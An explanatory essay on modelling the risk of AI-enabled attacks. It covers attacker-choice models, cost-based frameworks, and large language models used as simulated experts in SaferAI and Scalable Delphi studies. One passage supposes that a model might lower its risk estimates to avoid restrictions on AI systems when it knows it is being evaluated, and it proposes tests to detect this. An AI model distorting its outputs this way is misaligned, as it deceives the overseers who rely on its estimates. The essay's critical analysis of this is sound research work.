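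For a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which in this example means splitting the defence. The defender then doesn't need to estimate how likely it is that the attacker can test B, but splitting gives fewer expected deaths only if that probability is above 62.5%. If the attacker almost certainly can't test B, splitting leads to nearly 60,000 more expected deaths.

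The last example uses invented data to show how records of past attacks can mislead an expert. Attacks of type A succeeded in 46% of attempts and those of type B in 11%, so an expert would strengthen the defences against A. That would push attackers towards B, where both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers made most of the A attempts and very few of the B attempts. Any baseline that modellers take from past attacks has the same weakness, because it reflects who chose which attack at the time.

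### Modelling the choice

In a game model, the analyst describes each side's options and goals and calculates what the attacker would do. An appendix to the council's report, published by the National Academies, describes a three-move version. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources from the first move. The model searches for the investment that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best option, so nobody has to supply a probability of attack.

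DHS objected that such a model assumes an attacker who knows which choices will cause the most harm, when even the US government, after years of simulation work, can't always predict that. The model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, and no such data exist. The criticism is fair, and a model with an all-knowing attacker will tend to overestimate the risk. But according to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell argues that modeling an adversary's decisions like natural hazards may underestimate it. The two approaches could give rough upper and lower estimates.

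Another approach is to ask experts about attackers' goals and costs, and calculate the probability of an attack from the answers. Suppose a criminal group would gain $500,000 from a successful attack and has a 4% chance of success. An attempt is then worth $20,000 on average, and the group attacks only if an attempt costs less. If the experts think the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $50,000, there is a 25% chance that attacking is profitable. If AI halves the cost, that chance rises to 75%.

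Experts probably know more about what an attack costs than about how many groups will try it. The calculation also shows why the number of attackers may jump suddenly, which a smooth multiple of the baseline would not capture. The calculation works best for criminals who want money. DHS notes that terrorists' objectives are complex and hard to turn into a formula, and the same is true of a state trying to intimidate a rival. Experts' direct forecasts may also conflict with the calculated ones, as they often did in Gomez and colleagues' experiment.

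Organisers can also have people play the attacker. In the red-team games that the National Academies describe, each side has fixed resources, information and goals, and the red team tries to win as the adversary. The games can reveal unconventional plans that a formula would leave out, but a few games can't show how often real attackers would choose them.

### Costs in place of probabilities

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for AI-enabled cyberattacks measures the costs of an attack but does not model the attacker's decision to carry it out. According to Murray and colleagues, its developers chose representative attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents that involved AI. They then asked experts which steps are bottlenecks, defined as those that use at least 10% of the attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.

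Suppose an attack costs $100,000, made up of steps costing $60,000, $32,000 and $8,000. The first two are bottlenecks. If AI halves the cost of the largest step, the attack becomes 30% cheaper, while removing the smallest step saves only 8%. Researchers can test such savings by timing people at a task with and without AI, but they can't run a similar experiment on a criminal's decision to attack.

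The framework doesn't estimate yearly harm, because that depends on what attackers do with the savings. A gang with a fixed budget of $1 million could launch 14 attacks instead of 10, or launch 10 and keep the savings. Murray and colleagues focus more on the likelihood of each step, which suits their aim of estimating total damage. They think these likelihoods can also identify bottlenecks and may apply to more kinds of risk. For deciding where AI helps attackers most, cost seems the better measure, because it doesn't require anyone to guess how many people will attack.

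### Leaving the decision out

Modellers can also skip this probability and estimate only what happens once someone attacks. The National Research Council committee recommended removing the first stage of the DHS tree, which gave the frequency of attacks. It also wanted to remove the stage for repeated attacks, because every value in the model would change after the first attack.

An estimate conditional on an attempt is often enough to compare defences against the same attack. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and a success would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $500 million per attempt, and a safeguard that halves the chance of success prevents $250 million of that. Policymakers still need some idea of the number of attempts to decide what to pay for the safeguard. In slides on defending airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, von Winterfeldt (2014) varies the probability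 of an attempted attack within ten years from 0 to 1, so that users can see at what probability the best decision changes. He does the same for the share of attacks that the defence would deter. This answers part of Brown and Cox's objection, because it treats the attacker's reaction as a separate parameter.

The probability that an attack succeeds, given an attempt, still depends partly on the attacker's decisions. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker waits for a good opportunity. If the chance of success is 20% on a third of days, 50% on another third and 80% on the rest, an attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time, and one who waits for the best days succeeds 80% of the time. An expert estimating this probability must therefore assume something about how selective the attacker is.

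### Attempts and defenders in AI risk models

SaferAI's models multiply the parameters that this dispute is about. The ransomware panel disagreed most about quantities, including the numbers of attackers and attempts. Modellers can't drop those two without omitting part of AI's effect, because Murray and colleagues found that all four parameters contribute to uplift across their scenarios and that none dominates.

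The number of attempts and the success rate are also linked, because both depend on the attacker's choices. In the ransomware baseline, a group makes 200 attempts a year and 6.4% succeed, giving about 13 victims. Suppose AI makes attempts so cheap that the group stops choosing its targets carefully, tries 1,000 firms and succeeds with 3% of them. It then has 30 victims, 2.3 times as many. An expert who correctly predicts 1,000 attempts but estimates the success rate for carefully chosen targets will predict at least 64 victims. Modellers could reduce this error by also asking experts for the expected number of successful attacks per group and comparing it with the product of their separate answers.

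These models largely omit defenders' responses. Murray and colleagues call their mapping from AI capability to risk "static", meaning that a given benchmark score always gives the same risk values, whatever defenders have done since. If AI doubled attempts and raised the chance of success by half, the model would estimate three times the harm. If companies then used AI to bring the chance of success back to its old level, the harm would only double. The static estimate is useful as a warning of what happens if nobody reacts, but it is not a forecast. Jackson and colleagues see a similar gap in older cybersecurity frameworks, which assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

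Attackers also move between targets. If small firms improve their defences, a gang may switch from ransomware to invoice fraud. SaferAI models these as separate scenarios, and its ransomware model does not account for gangs that switch to fraud. A defence could therefore appear to prevent harm that it has only shifted to another scenario.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt's advice to estimate again after each new defence would help, but asking the ransomware panel everything twice would raise the number of answers each expert gives per round from 50 to 100. Asking only for the overall chance of success after defenders have had the same AI for a year would add five answers, one for each capability level. That wouldn't capture gangs changing targets, but it would show whether the panel expects defenders to cancel most of the uplift or hardly any.

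### When the baseline is zero

Uplift cannot be expressed as a multiple when the baseline is zero, as it is for amateurs attacking a uranium plant, and ratios are misleading even when the baseline is just very small. For example, if AI raises the number of attempts at an attack to one every ten years, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year, however small the baseline was.

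| Attempts per year without AI | Attempts per year with AI | Ratio | Increase in expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | $45 million |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | $49.5 million |
| 0 | 0.1 | None | $50 million |

The ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it depends almost entirely on the number without AI, which nobody can measure. A claim that AI makes an attack a hundred times likelier could therefore describe a serious danger or a negligible one. Because the increase in harm hardly depends on that baseline, modellers of rare attacks should ask experts for the absolute number of attempts with AI and report the difference in expected harm.

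The absolute number of attempts is still hard to estimate, but experts can build it up from estimates of how many groups would want to carry out the attack, what share of them lack only the skill or money that AI could supply, and how often such a group would try once it was able. If 50 groups want to attack, AI makes 4% of them able to, and each of those tries once every 20 years, the result is the 0.1 attempts a year in the table. Each part is uncertain, and more groups may want to attack once they learn that it has become possible. Comparing costs avoids the division by zero, since a fall from $50 million to $10 million is meaningful even if nobody has ever paid either price.

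Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years also puts an upper bound on the baseline risk. After twenty years without an attack, a constant yearly probability above about 14% can be rejected at the 5% level. That bound is loose, and it applies only to the attackers of those twenty years, who did not have the AI system that the experts are asked to imagine.

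## Language models in place of human experts

If five experts each made 50 estimates for each of SaferAI's nine scenarios, even a single round would require 2,250 estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore used simulated experts for the eight scenarios without a human panel. The simulated experts are large language models prompted to estimate as if they were specialists.

The researchers had some reason to expect simulated experts to work, because earlier studies had found that language models make reasonable, though not fully accurate, forecasts. They also argue that simulated experts would be useful even if they only matched human ones, because modellers could collect far more estimates for the same money.

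### The procedure

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, with five personas. Each persona is a written description of a cybersecurity specialist with a particular background. The prompt also contained the baseline for one parameter and a benchmark task, which stood for the hardest problem the attackers' AI could solve. It then led the model through a fixed sequence:

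1. Break the benchmark task into the steps needed to solve it, and judge how hard they are.
2. Work out what an AI with that ability could contribute to the attack.
3. Give a first estimate of the parameter.
4. Give a range, and examine what it would imply.
5. Give the final values.

In the fourth step, the model checks its own estimate and can narrow its range before giving a final answer. For example, if its range for the number of criminal groups extends to 500 and the baseline is 10, that implies AI might multiply the number of groups by 50.

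The human panel answered twice, with a discussion in between, but the simulated experts answered once. In early experiments, Murray and colleagues combined the five simulated answers and ran a second round, but this did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. This is unsurprising, because people in a discussion can share knowledge that only some of them had, while five copies of one model have the same knowledge.

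### Comparison with the human panel

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the human panel's scenario, ransomware against small firms. For probabilities, the two sets of estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of groups, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower than the human panel's, by up to 70%.

Because the model multiplies its parameters, the second gap matters much more. If the simulated experts put both the number of groups and the attempts per group 70% below the human figures, expected harm would be about eleven times lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In some cases, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated totals may be systematically too low. A human estimate of uplift for ransomware is therefore not comparable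 with a simulated one for sabotage, because part of any difference would come from who did the estimating.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which could reflect real agreement or personas that were too alike. The human panel's totals had longer upper tails when the assumed AI was more capable, but the simulated totals did not. Longer tails are a sensible response to questions about systems nobody has seen.

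Some simulated estimates fell as the benchmark task got harder, even though the prompt specified that the AI could also solve every easier task. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task looked, or may have judged difficulty more accurately than their ranking. Neither explanation would justify a lower estimate, because an AI that gains an ability and loses none should not become less useful to an attacker. The human estimates rose more smoothly, perhaps partly because the experts saw all five tasks at once and felt they should give a higher number each time.

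### Uplift below the baseline

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI of 2025 would reduce total harm. Their written reasons were that current AI tools slow skilled attackers down and can mislead them. This might happen occasionally, but a skilled attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it.

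Part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5 under SaferAI's formula. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 6 to 20, the average falls 48% to 12.3, even though the expert's best guess rose.

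Modellers could remove much of this effect by having the simulated experts also estimate the baseline in the same format, then using the ratio between the two estimates. This would not work for an attack with a baseline of zero.

### Scalable Delphi: questions with known answers

Nobody knows the true uplift for ransomware, so the comparison with the human panel cannot show which estimates are better. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz work at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, and Fritz co-authored SaferAI's cyber report.

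The known answers were the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hid each score in turn, showed a panel of five personas the remaining scores with descriptions of the agents, and had the panel estimate the hidden one. The table shows the average error in percentage points, next to the error from guessing the average of the remaining scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average |
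|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. On BountyBench, a panel can raise its correlation by knowing that agents fix software flaws far more often than they find them. Within a single type of task, the correlation on BountyBench was 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz checked whether the models had memorised the scores. Cybench's scores were the most likely to have been memorised, since an early version appeared before the models' training data ended. When the researchers asked for these scores without showing any others, the errors grew to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, so memorisation alone does not explain the results.

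When they also removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only numbers, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average produces a negative correlation in this test, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so the guess is lowest when the hidden score is highest. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, which shows that the estimates drew on knowledge about particular AI systems.

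This is good evidence that a simulated panel can place an AI system among similar ones. In one example, the model estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% on Cybench because it was weaker than a system that scored 60% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. Estimating how many criminals will use an AI system is a different kind of problem because there are no similar scores to compare. Even within the test, the panel's estimates for CyberGym deviated most when the hidden agent had outscored every agent the panel saw.

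The panels' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the researchers advise against reading them as confidence intervals.

### Scalable Delphi: human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies, using two rounds and a language model as mediator. The mediator summarised the first answers without attributing them to anyone, and each persona could revise its answers.

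The first was the malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed by an average of 5.0 percentage points from those of group A, the more pessimistic of the two human groups. The human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the panel must have been at least 11.6 points from group B. The panel's agreement with group A is not very reassuring unless group A was right.

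The second was SaferAI's ransomware panel. As in SaferAI's own comparison, the simulated panels tracked the human medians well on probabilities, but their estimates of counts depended heavily on which language model was used. The table shows the median estimates after the second round for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
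| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Using Opus 4.1's estimates instead of GPT-5.1's would raise expected harm 19-fold, even with every other parameter unchanged. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on a different Claude model, tended to give lower counts than the human experts, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so it is too general to conclude that language models underestimate the risk. In their written reasons, the two panels cited the same limits, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, so these reasons do not explain the gap.

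The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, the estimates of simulated and human panels were closest near known baselines and differed more the further the panels had to extrapolate.

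### A misread question

The ransomware study also shows that personas in a simulated panel can make the same mistake. The experts' briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and put the share of victims who pay at 30%. The question was about the average ransom, and the human panel started from $550,000, as SaferAI intended. Four of the five personas in each simulated panel instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

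The second round made one panel's estimates worse. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the others, the only Opus 4.1 persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

Opus 4.1's rationales did not reveal the misreading. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the reasoning traces, the working text a model generates before its answer. A human reviewer who read the rationales would have seen phrases such as "modest increases" and had no reason to suspect the starting point was 70% too low.

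When the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, every persona's initial estimate was within 6% of $550,000. A human panel would have needed another round of work to answer the new wording.

### Five personas, one model

Giving language models different personas adds little of the variety that different careers bring to a human panel. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. In the workshop study, giving all five panelists the same "superforecaster" persona instead of five different ones changed the panel's estimates by only two to three points.

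If the errors of five personas have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.2 independent experts. The narrow spread of their answers would then give modellers false confidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between base models. Jackson and colleagues likewise rank comparing models above comparing prompts as a research priority.

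Different language models learn from much of the same public text. Human specialists read the same reports, but some have also handled unpublished cases. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented subjects. This bias is a particular problem for SaferAI, which compared models with humans only on a well-documented crime and used models' estimates for sabotage and espionage without such a comparison.

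### Agreement with people who may be wrong

Comparing a language model's estimates with those of human experts is a reasonable first test, but a match shows accuracy only if the experts are accurate. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated novices' success with AI help about fivefold. A simulated panel that matched them would have been just as wrong, and one that gave the more accurate estimate of 6% would have seemed wrong until the trial ended.

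Jackson and colleagues describe the estimates in SaferAI's technical report on simulated experts, by Quarks and colleagues (December 2025), as internally coherent and plausible in direction, but not shown to be accurate in absolute terms. Registering simulated panels' predictions before trials like the one above would test that accuracy. Organisers could collect human forecasts at the same time and compare both with the result.

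### AI systems estimating the danger of AI

Jackson and colleagues also object that the tool producing the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed, a problem they call epistemic circularity.

A language model's estimates of uplift depend on its assumptions about what AI can do, and wrong assumptions will distort every scenario in the same direction. Opus 4.1's rationales described an AI that solves the whole benchmark as making technical skill widely available, which would multiply the number of criminal groups by about 18. GPT-5.1's rationales described it as an assistant close to a senior specialist, which would multiply them by 2.7. A panel of human experts usually includes more than one view on this, but a panel built on one model may include only one.

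More troublingly, a model might give low estimates because high ones would lead people to restrict systems like it. Jackson and colleagues warn that outputs may become more open to strategic distortion as systems become more capable and more aware of being evaluated. SaferAI's low counts are not good evidence of this, because the narrow ranges explain part of the shortfall and another Claude model gave far higher counts than the humans.

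Modellers could test whether a language model understates the risk from AI by asking it the same questions about help from an AI and help from a human consultant with the same skills. If the model consistently rated the consultant as more dangerous, for no reason a specialist would accept, they should distrust its estimates about AI. They could also check whether its estimates fall when the prompt says that a regulator will use them. A capable model might recognise such tests, so older and weaker models would be a useful comparison.

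Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of simulated experts than of human ones, so even accurate estimates from language models may not persuade them. This scepticism would be justified if a company used its own model to estimate the danger of its products.

### Cost, reruns and first drafts

The best argument for simulated experts is that they make elicitation affordable. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per panel and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. At those prices, nine scenarios would cost roughly $100 to $700. By comparison, SaferAI offered each participant in its first workshop $200 for a single parameter.

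Modellers can also repeat an elicitation after changing one thing. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians for sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. They claim only that the update was possible, not that its size was right. SaferAI could use reruns to test whether simulated experts give different totals when they estimate them directly and when they work through each step.

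Because language models are easy to rerun, modellers can keep adjusting the prompt until the estimates look sensible to them. The result would then reflect their own expectations. Modellers should settle on the prompts and models before seeing any estimates, and publish every run.

Simulated experts are probably most useful before a human panel starts. If four out of five personas misread a question, some people may misread it too, and the organisers can reword it for a few dollars. Their estimates could also serve as a first draft for human review, but reviewers will tend to anchor on them.

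### What a human checker can catch

One cybersecurity expert checked all the uplift values from SaferAI's simulated experts for implausible ones. The report's main text does not state how many the expert flagged or what the modellers did about them. The published results still include the two scenarios in which AI reduced total harm, so either the expert found the underlying values plausible or the modellers kept them anyway.

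A search for implausible values will catch a nonsensical probability, but not a consistent bias. If the human panel would have estimated 30 criminal groups and a simulated expert estimates 12, the lower figure looks reasonable beside a baseline of 10. The reviewer would have to form an independent estimate to notice the difference, and nobody can do that carefully for thousands of values.

It would be better for people to estimate the parameters on which the simulated and human panels disagreed. Each scenario has three main quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the harm per success. Estimating these for today's best AI and for one that solves every benchmark task would take 54 answers across nine scenarios (3 × 2 × 9), about as many as each member of the ransomware panel gave in one round. Several people could estimate the quantities before seeing any simulated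 figures, and simulated experts could estimate the probabilities, where their answers have so far been close to the human panel's.

People should estimate at least a few parameters in every scenario, because a correction to a language model's estimates that works for ransomware could fail for sabotage. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* studies a similar correction for experiments that compare two versions of a product. It reports that adjusting language-model predictions against human data recovered the true effect, but only with specific methods. The assumptions behind the adjustment cannot be verified for a new case, and they become less plausible the further that case is from past experiments.
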